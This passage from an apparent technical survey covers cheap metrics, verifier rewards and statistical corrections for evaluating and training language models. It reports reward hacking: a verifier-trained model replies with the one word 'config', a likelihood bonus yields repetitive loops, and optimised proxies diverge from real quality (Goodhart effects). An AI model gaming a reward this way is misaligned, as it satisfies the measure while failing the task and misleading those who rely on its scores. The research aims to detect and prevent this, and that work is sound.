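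### Why word overlap beat embeddings

Comparing meanings instead of words would be an obvious improvement to FLIP. An embedding represents a text, or each of its tokens, as a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Wang and colleagues tested several measures, using four Qwen3 models to infer the instructions.

| Measure of similarity | Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 |
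|---|---|
| Word-level F1 | 37.4% |
| BERTScore, which compares token embeddings | 36.1% |
| BLEU, without the brevity penalty | 34.9% |
| Similarity score from Qwen3 32B | 31.8% |
| RoBERTa embeddings of the whole text | 27.7% |
| Similarity score from the model that inferred the instruction | 21.0% |

Wang and colleagues suggest, from reading examples, that embeddings are too forgiving. The two instructions about the French Revolution have similar meanings, but an answer that gives an overview when the user wanted a list should lose points. "New York City" and "Los Angeles" are close in embedding space, although swapping them changes the task completely. Instructions are short, so a single wrong word matters, and it lowers F1 directly. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it separately. BERTScore is only 1.3 points behind F1, and it did slightly better with one of the four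 models. The result may not carry over to whole answers, where good paraphrases are common. When Chang and colleagues trained on BERTScore with five references instead of BLEU, the average stayed at 44.2.

A still simpler reward would be the word overlap between the instruction and the answer, with no inference step. A model could get a perfect score by copying the instruction. In Wang and colleagues' tests, choosing the best of up to 16 answers by this metric always worked less well than choosing by FLIP, and on two of four benchmarks the chosen answers got worse as the number of candidates grew.

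FLIP has a milder form of the same weakness, because an answer that restates the instruction makes that instruction easier to infer. Wang and colleagues inserted paraphrased instructions into bad answers, and FLIP still did better than judges under comparable attacks. However, a fixed set of altered answers is a weaker test than thousands of training updates that favour any restatement that raises the reward. Wang and colleagues leave defences against such attacks to future work.

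### When a verifier rewards empty answers

Some instructions include constraints that a short program can check, such as a word limit. These programs, called verifiers, make fast and repeatable rewards, but they measure only whether a response meets the constraint. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) describes a request to explain a Python function without using any word more than five times. A model trained on the verifier alone replied with the single word "config". The reply satisfies the constraint, but GPT-5.6 Sol gave it 1 out of 10 for quality.

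This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. The damage was large in all five set-ups that Yoon and colleagues trained (two small Qwen3 models, each with and without a reasoning stage, and Tülu 3 8B). On average, training on the verifier raised the share of prompts whose constraints were satisfied from 27.0% to 44.9% but lowered judged quality from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. Publicly released OLMo 3 models show a similar pattern after this kind of training.

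Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to identify what the verifier leaves out. For a request x, constraints c and answer y,

p(y | x, c) ∝ p(c | y, x) × p(y | x)

The verifier stands in for p(c | y, x), the probability that the answer meets the constraints. The reward has no term for p(y | x), how plausible the answer is as a reply to the request. For example, p(y | x) is very low for a one-word reply to a request for an explanation.

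GRPO training often keeps a frozen copy of the original model, which can supply this missing quantity as the average log probability per token, ℓ. Because ℓ is Louapre's surprise with the sign reversed, rewarding it directly encourages loops. When Yoon and colleagues added a bonus that grows with ℓ, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model learned to write long, repetitive text. Average length rose from 485 to 1,677 tokens, the share of distinct two-token sequences fell from 0.71 to 0.18, and judged quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

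### CALIF

Their solution, CALIF, rewards a range of likelihoods instead of the highest one. Before training, the original model writes one answer to the request with the constraints and another to the request alone. The log probabilities of these answers given only the request, ℓ₀ and ℓ₁, become the lower and upper bounds. If v is the share of constraints that an answer satisfies, the reward is

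- v, if ℓ is below ℓ₀
- v + 0.1, if ℓ is between ℓ₀ and ℓ₁ and v is above zero
- 0, if ℓ is above ℓ₁

Suppose ℓ₀ is −1.8, ℓ₁ is −1.0, and three answers satisfy every constraint. A one-word reply with ℓ = −5 gets a reward of 1, a full answer with ℓ = −1.3 gets 1.1, and a repetitive loop with ℓ = −0.5 gets 0.

The bonus is small enough that an empty reply that meets the constraints earns far more than a good answer that doesn't. It still affects training when all the answers in a group satisfy the constraints, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation and the bonus alone then determines which answers training favours. This may be why CALIF preserved quality at every bonus that Yoon and colleagues tried, from 0.001 to 1.

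Louapre also set a target for surprise, but used the same value, 1.2, for every prompt. CALIF sets a range for each prompt, since some prompts call for more surprising answers than others. Both bounds are necessary. In the small Qwen model, removing the lower bound reduced quality to 2.16, the same as with the verifier alone, and removing the upper bound reduced it to 3.51.

With the full range, the five set-ups averaged 34.6% on constraints and 4.59 on quality. CALIF kept quality at its original level but achieved only 43% of the verifier's improvement on constraints. Some of the verifier's extra improvement came from worthless replies like "config". A stronger penalty for departing from the original model, the usual remedy for reward hacking, did worse than CALIF. In the small Qwen model, a penalty strong enough to preserve quality raised constraint satisfaction only from 22.2% to 23.0%,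 while CALIF raised it to 28.8%.

### CALIF against judges as rewards

Yoon and colleagues also tried replacing the likelihood bonus with one based on a judge's score. An answer earned the extra 0.1 if it satisfied at least one constraint and its judge score exceeded the judge's average on the training data. They tested two judges, the original model itself and a stronger 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They compared the three rewards on 11 metrics, two from IFBench (the benchmark of verifiable constraints) and nine from three benchmarks that grade answers against detailed rubrics.

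CALIF beat both judges on 10 of the 11 metrics for Tülu 3 8B and on 7 of 11 for Qwen3 4B with reasoning. The main exception was response quality as scored by a judge.

| Reward | Quality, Tülu 3 8B | Quality, Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| CALIF | 5.23 | 4.95 |
| Original model as judge | 4.64 | 5.23 |
| Stronger judge | 5.43 | 5.32 |

The judges had an advantage on this metric because they graded training answers with the same prompt that GPT-5.6 Sol later used to measure quality. The threshold may have hurt their results on the other metrics, since it reduced each score to a yes or no. A judge reward based on expected grades might have done better.

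The result for Tülu is convincing, but the one for Qwen is closer to a draw. Several of the Qwen differences are smaller than the variation between repeated evaluations, and metrics from the same benchmark overlap, so the 11 metrics aren't independent tests. Even if CALIF only matched the judge, it would be preferable because it takes less compute. Training Tülu meant scoring about three million answers (95,373 prompts, eight answers each, four passes). A judge has to write a grade for each answer, while CALIF needs at most one extra pass through a model already in memory.

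### Where the information comes from

Each of these metrics compares the answer with something that already contains information about what a good answer would be, so none of them measures quality by itself.

| Reward | Source of the information | Work per answer |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Reference answer | Counting word sequences |
| Reference probability | Reference answer | One pass through the model in training |
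| Backward inference | The instruction | Generating one inferred instruction |
| CALIF | Verifier, and the original model's own answers | Running the verifier and at most one extra pass |

BLEU and CALIF both limit what training can achieve when used as rewards. BLEU is highest when the answer copies the reference, so it can't reward an answer for being better than the reference. CALIF relies on the original model already answering the request well without constraints, and it gives no reward to answers that are more probable under the original model than its own unconstrained answer.

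Reference answers are less scarce than they used to be, because a strong model can write thousands of them for a few hundred dollars. They could even be available for steering, since Louapre's prompted model mentioned the Eiffel Tower far more gracefully than his steered one and its answers could have served as references. Reference answers are still missing when no available model can do the task well, and they are unreliable when good answers share little wording.

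The instruction is always available, but it often contains no information about the quality that matters. A model would probably infer the same question from a flattering answer as from an honest one, so backward inference can't be used to train against sycophancy. Wang and colleagues also exclude one-word answers, which contain too little information, and harmful requests, where the right response is a refusal and a close match with the instruction would be a bad sign.

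Verifiers only exist for properties that a program can check. Judges in most steering experiments grade honesty, compassion or coherence, which no short program can check. The judge's scores are therefore the only remaining source of information about these properties. A researcher can use a small sample of those scores to fit a metric that takes less compute to run, as the AutoMetrics method does.

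## Fitting cheap metrics to a small sample of expensive scores

A researcher can use a small sample of judge scores to combine several cheap metrics into one that predicts those scores, or to correct the average of a biased metric. Most research on these methods treats people as the expensive scorers and LLM judges as the cheap ones, but the algebra is the same when the judge is expensive and a measure such as surprise or repetition is cheap. In both cases, a label is a score from the scorer the researcher trusts, and a cheap score is a substitute for it.

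### AutoMetrics

*AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds a metric from a task description and fewer than 100 human labels. The labels can be ratings, thumbs up or down, or behaviour such as accepting a suggested edit. A language model writes 17 candidate judge prompts: ten for single criteria, five with detailed rubrics, one with example scores and one tuned on the labels. The software adds them to a bank of 48 published metrics, 19 of which work without a reference answer, and keeps the 30 candidates whose descriptions best match the task.

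The next step, partial least squares regression, turns the 30 candidates into a single score. It rescales every metric to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then finds the weights w, with a total length of 1, that maximise

cov(Xw, y)²

Here X holds the metric scores and y the labels. The solution gives each metric a weight proportional to its correlation with the labels. If two metrics have correlations of 0.4 and 0.3, their weights are 0.8 and 0.6. Ryan and colleagues keep the five metrics with the largest weights, refit, and drop any generated metric whose weight is negative. The method still works when there are nearly as many metrics as labels, where ordinary regression mostly fits noise. But it ignores overlap between metrics, so two near-copies of the same metric both get full weight.

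The table gives Kendall's τ with human labels when Qwen3 32B does the judging.

| Task | Best published metric | LLM judge | AutoMetrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence simplification | 0.246 | 0.294 | 0.316 |
| Chatbot helpfulness | 0.327 | 0.334 | 0.342 |
| Product descriptions | 0.193 | 0.272 | 0.382 |
| Code completion | 0.138 | 0.025 | 0.145 |
| Travel planning | 0.074 | 0.276 | 0.365 |

Ryan and colleagues report that AutoMetrics improves on an LLM judge by up to 33.4% on product descriptions, but that figure doesn't match their published correlations. The correlation rises by 40% with Qwen3 and more than doubles with GPT-4o mini, from 0.161 to 0.334. The 33.4% may be the 0.334 correlation misread as an improvement. The gain with Qwen3 is uncertain, because the 95% confidence intervals are ±0.05 for AutoMetrics and ±0.13 for the judge.

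AutoMetrics' performance levelled off at about 80 labels on the three datasets tested with different numbers of labels. With fewer labels, the results depended heavily on which examples were sampled. Travel planning had only 37 training examples, and there the GPT-4o mini version of AutoMetrics had a correlation of −0.034, compared with 0.199 for the plain judge.

### The fitted metric still calls a judge

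AutoMetrics reduces the need for human labels, but it can increase the number of judge calls. In Ryan and colleagues' product-description example, all five selected metrics are judge prompts. Scoring the 3,520 answers in the example sweep with all five would take 17,600 calls, compared with 10,560 for AxBench's three grades. The bank of published metrics also includes reward models, so only its simple measures, such as word overlap and length, take almost no compute.

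Ryan and colleagues also tried leaving out the generated judge prompts. On development data, this barely changed the correlation for chatbot helpfulness (from 0.387 to 0.376) or code completion (from 0.152 to 0.155), but lowered it from 0.474 to 0.389 for product descriptions and from 0.329 to 0.258 for travel planning. Published metrics seem to be enough for some tasks, but the generated prompts help on tasks for which nobody has designed a metric.

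They also used a fitted metric as a reward for an agent that handles simulated airline customers in the τ-bench benchmark. The agent attempted 25 training tasks eight times each, and a program checked whether each attempt succeeded, which gave 200 labels. From these labels, AutoMetrics produced three judge prompts, which covered membership benefits, when to transfer a customer to a person, and compliance with airline rules. The optimiser GEPA then rewrote the agent's instructions over the course of 2,000 attempts, using either the fitted metric or the program's success check as the reward.

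Success on 25 other tasks rose from 60% to 72% with the fitted metric and to 68% with the program's verdict. The two rewards performed about equally well, since the 4-point difference is a single task. The result is encouraging for fitted judges, but it isn't evidence that surprise or repetition can replace a judge, because all three components call a language model. Rewriting instructions also gives a system less freedom to exploit a metric than changing thousands of steering coefficients or billions of weights does.

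### Weighting metrics by noise as well as correlation

AutoMetrics weights each metric by its correlation with the labels on individual answers. A search usually compares averages over several answers, so the noise in each average also matters. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues, 2023) studies the same problem in A/B tests, where a company shows two versions of a product to random groups of users. The outcome that matters may take months to appear, so the company has to decide using measures that respond sooner.

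They define the quality of such a measure as the correlation between its observed effect in an experiment and the true effect on the outcome:

quality = r / √(1 + noise variance / true variance)

Here r is the correlation between the two true effects. The noise variance is how much the measured effect varies by chance within one experiment, and the true variance is how much the true effect varies between experiments.

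In steering, each experiment would be a setting and the outcome would be the judge's average score. Suppose metric A has r = 0.9 and a noise ratio of 8 with 10 answers per setting, and metric B has r = 0.6 and a noise ratio of 1.

| Answers per setting | Quality of A | Quality of B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.57 |

B is the better guide with 10 answers per setting, and A is better with 100. An early search with few answers should therefore rely on steady metrics, and a larger final comparison should rely on the metrics that track the judge most closely. The constants in Louapre's auxiliary cost are fixed, so they cannot adjust to the number of answers.

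The same formula extends to a weighted sum of metrics, and maximising it is mathematically the same as choosing investments for the highest return per unit of risk. Two metrics that move together are like two shares that rise and fall together, so the method doesn't give both a large weight, which avoids the double counting in AutoMetrics.

Estimating r requires past experiments with data on both the metrics and the outcome. The raw correlation between them can be misleading if chance affects both in the same way. In a synthetic example from Tripuraneni and colleagues, the true effects correlate at 0.2, and the noise correlates at 0.7 and has twice the variance of the true effects, so the observed correlation is (0.2 + 2 × 0.7) / 3 = 0.53. Steering has the same problem, because the judge and the metric score the same answers, and a lucky set of answers can improve both. Tripuraneni and colleagues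 use a statistical model to estimate the true effects and the noise separately.

They tested the method on 307 A/B tests from a recommendation system. On held-out tests, the combined metric had a quality of 0.302, compared with 0.279 for an earlier way of combining the same three metrics and 0.258 for the best single metric. The gain is modest, and it depends on new experiments resembling old ones. In steering, weights fitted to sweeps over some concepts might not suit a concept that makes the model fail in a new way.

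### Control variates

A metric can also help without being a good predictor, if the aim is only to estimate a system's average score. The control-variate method gives labels to a random sample of n answers and cheap scores to many more. If y is a label and x a cheap score, the estimate is

estimate = average y − β × (average x of labelled answers − average x of all answers)

Suppose 100 labelled answers average 0.50 on the judge score and 0.30 on the cheap score, while all answers average 0.26 on the cheap score. With β = 1.5, the estimate is 0.50 − 1.5 × (0.30 − 0.26) = 0.44. The method lowers the estimate because the labelled sample happened to contain better answers than usual.

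For a fixed β, the estimate is unbiased whatever x measures, because the difference in brackets averages to zero over random samples. Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025), in *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, give the standard result for the best β and the variance it achieves when cheap scores are plentiful:

β = Cov(x, y) / Var(x)

variance = (1 − ρ²) × Var(y) / n

Here ρ is the correlation between the labels and the cheap scores. In practice β is estimated from the labelled sample itself, which usually introduces only negligible bias.

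| Correlation ρ | Remaining variance, 1 − ρ² | Equivalent increase in labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.91 | 1.1 times |
| 0.45 | 0.80 | 1.25 times |
| 0.71 | 0.50 | 2 times |
| 0.90 | 0.19 | 5.3 times |

The benefit falls quickly as the correlation drops. Halving the correlation from 0.9 to 0.45 cuts the share of labels saved from 81% to 20%. The sign of the correlation makes no difference, so a metric that falls as quality rises is just as useful.

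In practice, correlations have mostly been low. When Zhou and colleagues estimated how often people prefer one chat model to another, the method saved up to 12.2% of human labels with an existing automatic evaluator and 24.8% with a fine-tuned one. Those savings imply correlations of about 0.35 and 0.50. AutoMetrics would do similarly well on sentence simplification, where its τ of 0.32 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about 0.48 if the scores are normally distributed. Using it would be equivalent to having 1.3 times as many labels.

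Louapre's correlation of −0.90 between repetition and fluency looks much better, but it pools answers from all steering strengths. Estimating the average at one strength depends on the correlation among answers at that strength, which is probably weaker.

### Noise in the labels

Even a perfect metric cannot remove noise that comes from the expensive scorer. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, express this with γ, the variance between repeated labels for one answer divided by the variance in true quality between answers:

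equivalent increase in labels = (1 + γ) / (1 − ρ² + γ)

Here ρ is the correlation with the noise-free score. When people rated the overall quality of summaries for the paper, γ was 1, so even a metric with ρ = 1 would only have been as useful as doubling the number of labels. In the paper's experiments on summaries and answers to questions, the actual saving was 7% to 13%.

LLM judges have the same limitation. The judge of spacecraft-trajectory solutions had a single-grading reliability of 0.748, which makes γ = 0.252 / 0.748 = 0.34 and limits the gain to a factor of about four. Noise has already lowered any ρ calculated from single grades, so the simpler factor of 1 − ρ² applies in that case.

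Chaganty and colleagues suggest improving the labels as well as the metric. Measuring how much people had to edit a summary, instead of asking for a rating, reduced the variance between annotators threefold. But it cost about $0.40 per summary instead of $0.15.

### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a closely related method that gives valid confidence intervals without any assumptions about the model that supplies the cheap scores. It starts from the average cheap score and adds the average error on the labelled sample. A later version, PPI++, also has a multiplier λ:

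estimate = λ × (average x of N unlabelled answers) + average (y − λx) of n labelled answers

The estimate is the ordinary average of the labels when λ is 0, and the average cheap score plus a correction for bias when λ is 1. With a weak metric, setting λ to 1 can make the estimate worse than using the labels alone. If both scores have a variance of 1 and correlate at 0.45, y − x has a variance of 1 + 1 − 0.9 = 1.1, compared with 1 for the labels. With λ = 0.45 and plentiful unlabelled answers, the variance falls to 0.80, as with a control variate.

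Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, also give the variance for a limited number of unlabelled answers. With the best λ it is

variance = (Var(y) / n) × (1 − ρ² × N / (n + N))

With 100 labels and a correlation of 0.9, adding 100 unlabelled answers is equivalent to having about 170 labels. Adding 900 instead is equivalent to having about 370, and adding 9,900 is equivalent to having about 500.

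In steering, the model has to generate these extra answers, which takes time. At the speeds Robertson and colleagues measured, generating 1,000 answers and judging 100 would take about 40 minutes. Generating and judging 370 answers would give the same precision in under 17 minutes. Prediction-powered inference is therefore a poor fit for a small local judge. It is much more useful when the labels come from people or an expensive model.

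Skipping the correction can lead to badly wrong conclusions. Gao and colleagues tested the method on machine translation, with human ratings as the labels. When they used only scores from GEMBA, an LLM-based metric, their nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference between two systems about 30% of the time. The large sample made the intervals narrow but did not remove the metric's bias. Prediction-powered intervals using the same metric contained the true difference close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than intervals from human ratings alone.

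### PRECISE and its 100 labels

*PRECISE* (2026) uses prediction-powered inference to estimate the share of a search engine's top few results that are relevant. Divekar (2026) summarises the method and its results in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*.

On a public set of shopping searches, 30 human labels alone gave a standard error of 4.45. Adding judgements from Claude 3 Sonnet on 60,000 searches reduced it to 3.50. The same reduction would have taken about 18 more human labels, so the $946 spent on the judge comes to roughly $50 per label saved. But Divekar also found that 3,000 judged searches worked almost as well as 60,000. At the same price per search, those would cost about $47, or $2.50 per label saved. Enlarging the cheap sample beyond about 100 times the size of the labelled one adds little precision for the money.

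Another test of the method compared three versions of a working search system, using 8,400 judge scores and 100 human labels that took experts two hours. The corrected estimates ranked the versions in the same order as a later A/B test, in which the best version raised daily sales by 4.07%. Three versions can be ranked in only six ways, so a single match is weak evidence for the method. The judge's uncorrected scores were too high for all three versions and could not distinguish between them. An equal error for every version would not have changed their order, so the judge probably also understated the differences between them.

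### Comparing two settings

A researcher choosing between two settings needs the difference between their average scores, and should use the same prompts for both. The method then applies with y as the difference in judge scores on one prompt and x as the difference in cheap scores. The number of labels saved depends on the correlation between x and y, and Gao and colleagues propose using this correlation to choose metrics. The square of the correlation, averaged over all pairs of systems, is the share of labels each metric would save.

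This is a stricter test than a pooled correlation, because differences in difficulty between prompts largely cancel out. Using different prompts for the two systems also increased the variance of the prediction-powered estimate, by 11% to 167% on average in the six translation datasets.

The formulas assume roughly normal averages and a well-estimated λ, which small samples may not provide. In simulations with few labels and extreme values, the standard test produced false positives more often than its nominal 5% rate. Gao and colleagues offer a permutation test for these cases, which recalculates the result after randomly swapping the two systems' scores. It produced fewer false positives but detects fewer real differences.

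### Calibrating a cheap judge to a stronger one

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) tests whether one small set of labels can serve several systems. The experiment is close to the problem of replacing an LLM judge because both scorers are LLMs. GPT-5 supplied the labels, and GPT-4.1 nano supplied the cheap scores at about one sixteenth of the cost. The study compared five systems on 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts: a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the same model with a new random seed, the same model with a different system prompt, a larger Llama model, and a system instructed to be unhelpful.

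Isotonic regression converts cheap scores to the scale of the labels by finding the best-fitting curve that never goes down. Suppose cheap scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 have labels of 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.8. The labels for 2 and 3 are in the wrong order, so the method replaces both with their average, giving 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8 and leaving the overall average unchanged. A further correction, like the one in prediction-powered inference, adds the average error on the labelled sample.

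Calibration greatly improved the estimates of average quality but only slightly improved the ranking of systems. Confidence intervals from raw cheap scores never contained the true average, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. The share of system pairs ranked correctly rose from 90.9% to 91.8%, and to 94.4% when calibration also used answer length.

The small gain in ranking makes sense, because a curve that never goes down can't reverse the order of two answers. If a cheap metric gives the wrong answer to a prompt a higher score, this kind of calibration can't fix the ranking. Including length in the calibration can fix it, because the cheap judge may score long answers higher whatever their quality.

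With labels for 5% of about 5,000 prompts, Landesberg and Narayan ranked 99% of pairs correctly for $4.05, compared with $55 for scoring everything with GPT-5. The savings come from reusing the labels, all of which came from the original model's answers. Four of the ten pairs include the deliberately unhelpful system, which makes the ranking easier than it would be among five similar settings.

### Checking whether the correction carries over

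Reusing a calibration on a new system is safe only if its average error on that system's answers is still zero. Landesberg and Narayan test this by labelling a small sample of the answers and averaging the label minus the calibrated score. The larger model, the new prompt and the new seed all passed. The unhelpful system failed, with an average error of −0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. The calibrated judge had greatly overrated its answers, although the system still ranked last.

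All five systems received the same prompts, so the failure came entirely from the new kind of answer. Steering creates the same risk because a higher α can change how the model writes on every prompt.

They recommend 50 to 200 labels for each check. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, the 95% confidence interval for their average is about ±0.06 with 50 labels and ±0.03 with 200. Either sample is large enough to detect an average error of 0.31, but not one of 0.02, which could still change the order of two similar settings.

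The labelled sample also has to be representative. In a separate experiment on pairs of answers, about 51% of the test examples were positive, and calibrating on a sample with only 30% positives made the estimate too low by 0.14. A sample of mostly gibberish, labelled to find out where steering breaks the text, therefore needs reweighting before it is used to estimate average quality.

### Why a search needs new labels

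For a fixed system, one random sample of answers is enough to measure a cheap metric's bias and remove it from the average. But a search keeps producing new systems, and the metric may overrate each one's answers in a new way. Chaganty and colleagues describe this in summarisation contests, where developers optimised their systems for ROUGE, a measure of word overlap. The systems' summaries eventually matched human-written ones on ROUGE, but their human ratings had hardly improved.

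The correction therefore has to follow the search, but labelling every setting separately would take too many judged answers. With 50 labels for each of the 110 settings in the example sweep, it would take 5,500, more than the 3,520 in the whole sweep. It makes more sense to discard the clearly bad settings using the cheap metric, then judge a random sample of answers from the remaining settings and refit. If five settings remain, judging 50 answers from each would take 250 judged answers, or 750 judge calls with AxBench's three grades per answer.

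The winning setting needs a new set of judged answers. The highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high, even when each estimate is unbiased, because the search chose that setting partly because it scored well by chance on the old answers.

Between rounds, a researcher can check without new labels whether cheap scores fall outside the range of the labelled sample. Isotonic regression gives the same estimate to every answer above the highest cheap score in that sample. Landesberg and Narayan treat more than 5% of a new system's scores falling outside the range as a warning sign. A search that raises the cheap metric will tend to move into this region, where the calibrated score can no longer separate the candidates and new labels are needed to tell whether they are any better.

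## Why a correlated metric can fail once it is optimised

Optimising a metric changes which answers the model writes, so a correlation with judge scores measured on earlier answers may no longer hold. That correlation may also have been the wrong one to rely on from the start, because a pooled correlation doesn't measure how well the metric ranks similar answers.

### A correlation that comes from steering strength

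Suppose a researcher generates four answers at each of three steering strengths and records each answer's 3-gram repetition and expected fluency grade. At every strength, the four answers cover all four combinations of the values below.

| Strength α | Repetition | Expected fluency grade |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.00 or 0.10 | 1.6 or 2.0 |
| 8 | 0.20 or 0.30 | 1.0 or 1.4 |
| 10 | 0.40 or 0.50 | 0.4 or 0.8 |

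Over all 12 answers, repetition and fluency correlate at −0.89, almost the same as the −0.90 in Louapre's sweep. At any single strength the correlation is exactly 0, because a repetitive answer is as likely as any other to have the higher fluency grade. The law of total covariance separates the two effects:

covariance = covariance of the group averages + average covariance within groups

In this example, the first term is −0.08 and the second is 0. Repetition would be a good guide for choosing α, but picking the least repetitive of several answers at α = 8 would not improve fluency. Louapre's test of a repetition penalty suggests some link between repetition and fluency in his real answers at a fixed α, but the −0.90 doesn't indicate how strong that link is.

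Pooling answers across prompts can also make a useful metric look weak. Poems tend to have higher surprise than factual answers, regardless of steering. Surprise could therefore rank the answers to each prompt well and still correlate weakly with judge scores when the prompts are pooled.

### Choosing the best of four answers

In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) measured the difference between pooled and within-prompt correlation on 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts, each with four answers from Llama models. GPT-5 graded every answer from 0 to 100, and the highest-graded answer won, with ties broken at random. Landesberg compared the winners with the dataset's reference scores.

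The correlation between grades and reference scores was 0.47 when pooled across prompts, but only 0.27 within prompts. GPT-5 used about 20 different grades and gave the same grade to both answers in 67% of the pairs that shared a prompt. Choosing by grade achieved 21.0% of the gain that a perfect choice would have achieved over a random one.

Most of the pooled correlation came from differences between prompts, which accounted for 74% of the variance in the grades and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. The pooled correlation is therefore

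r = r_between × √(0.74 × 0.81) + r_within × √(0.26 × 0.19) = 0.41 + 0.06

With no ability at all to rank answers to the same prompt, GPT-5 would still have had a pooled correlation of 0.41.

If the scores are jointly normal, the share of the gain captured equals the within-prompt correlation ρ. To see why, rescale the judge's score s and the reference score y to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 within each prompt. Then

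y = ρs + √(1 − ρ²)·e

where e is independent of s. Choosing the highest s doesn't favour high or low values of e, so e averages zero among the winners. The highest of four values of s averages 1.03, so the winner's y averages 1.03ρ. A perfect choice would average 1.03 and a random one 0, which makes the share 1.03ρ / 1.03 = ρ.

This predicts 27%, somewhat more than the 21.0% observed, probably because the grades weren't normally distributed. If a judge gives most answers the same high grade and occasionally gives a much lower one, the low grades raise the correlation but don't help choose among the answers tied at the top. The rule worked reasonably well for five other judges, which Landesberg tested on 500 of the prompts.

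| Judge | Pooled correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Share of gain captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The within-prompt correlation predicts the share captured to within six percentage points for every judge, while the pooled correlation overstates it by 11 to 23 points.

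The 21.0% may not be typical of GPT-5, which captured 79.8% in a 40-prompt pilot in the same paper. The reference scores may also come from another model rather than from humans, since GPT-5 itself supplied the labels in Landesberg and Narayan's earlier study of the same mix of Llama systems.

Including obviously bad answers in an evaluation makes a judge or metric look better than it is. When Landesberg added a fifth answer from a deliberately unhelpful system, the pooled correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and the share of gain captured rose to 67.2%, although GPT-5 was no better at separating the original four answers. A steering sweep that continues until the model writes gibberish inflates a metric's correlation in the same way.

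### Selecting for errors

Even a metric with a good within-group correlation looks better after a search than it deserves, because the search favours answers that the metric overrates. Let V be an answer's quality, X the metric's error and U = V + X the metric itself, all with mean 0. If V and X are independent and normal, the expected quality of an answer whose metric is u is

E[V | U = u] = u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

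The fraction is the slope of the regression line of V on U, which is Cov(V, U) / Var(U). Since X is independent of V, Cov(V, U) equals Var(V). For normal variables, the regression line gives the exact conditional average.

The fraction also equals the square of the correlation between metric and quality. If the correlation is 0.5, an answer that scores 4 on the metric has an expected quality of 1 and an expected error of 3. At a score of 8, expected quality is 2 and expected error is 6. The metric overstates the improvement fourfold, but expected quality keeps rising, so further optimisation does no harm.

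In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) derive this result and point out that it cannot explain their experiments, in which quality eventually fell. Quality can fall only if the errors have a different distribution or depend on quality.

### Rare, large errors

Suppose that quality is normal with standard deviation 1 and that the metric is exactly right for 999 answers in 1,000. The remaining answer has average quality, but the metric overrates it by 10. The correlation between metric and quality is then 0.95. The table shows what happens when a researcher keeps only answers that score above a threshold on the metric.

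| Threshold | Average quality of the answers kept | Average quality if the metric had no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.52 | 1.53 |
| 2 | 2.27 | 2.37 |
| 3 | 1.89 | 3.28 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 4.23 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 5.19 |

Excellent answers become rare much faster than overrated ones as the threshold rises. At a threshold of 4, about 97% of the answers kept are overrated, and the selection is barely better than a random sample.

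Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. If the errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the average quality of the selected answers returns to its original level as the threshold rises. With independent errors whose tails are light enough, average quality keeps increasing, provided that quality has no upper limit. (The errors in the table never exceed 10, so they aren't formally heavy-tailed, but they have the same effect at these thresholds.)

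The usual safeguard in training is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained model and the original. Kwa and colleagues show that this penalty can fail when the metric has a heavy tail. If a model learns to give an answer 1% of the time that the original gave one time in a million, the divergence is only about 0.08, using natural logarithms. If the metric overrates that answer by 1,000, the average metric rises by about 10. When more extreme errors are available, a smaller divergence is enough to produce the same false gain.

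The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked mostly light-tailed, and when they searched for token sequences with extreme rewards, they found nothing that could be exploited this easily. Heavy tails are also unlikely to be a problem for many of the easily computed metrics used in steering. Repetition, for example, always lies between 0 and 1, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart.

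But their reassuring results depend on the assumption that errors are independent of quality, which they doubt is true in practice. The assumption is often clearly false for cheap metrics. The one-word reply "config" received the full reward from Yoon and colleagues' verifier because it left out everything that would have made it useful. The reward for satisfying the constraints was capped at 1, but training still made the answers worse.

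### The rise and fall of quality

Gao and colleagues measured how far optimisation can go before quality falls. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, took the place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, optimised language models against the small ones, and tracked the gold score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gold score followed

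best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

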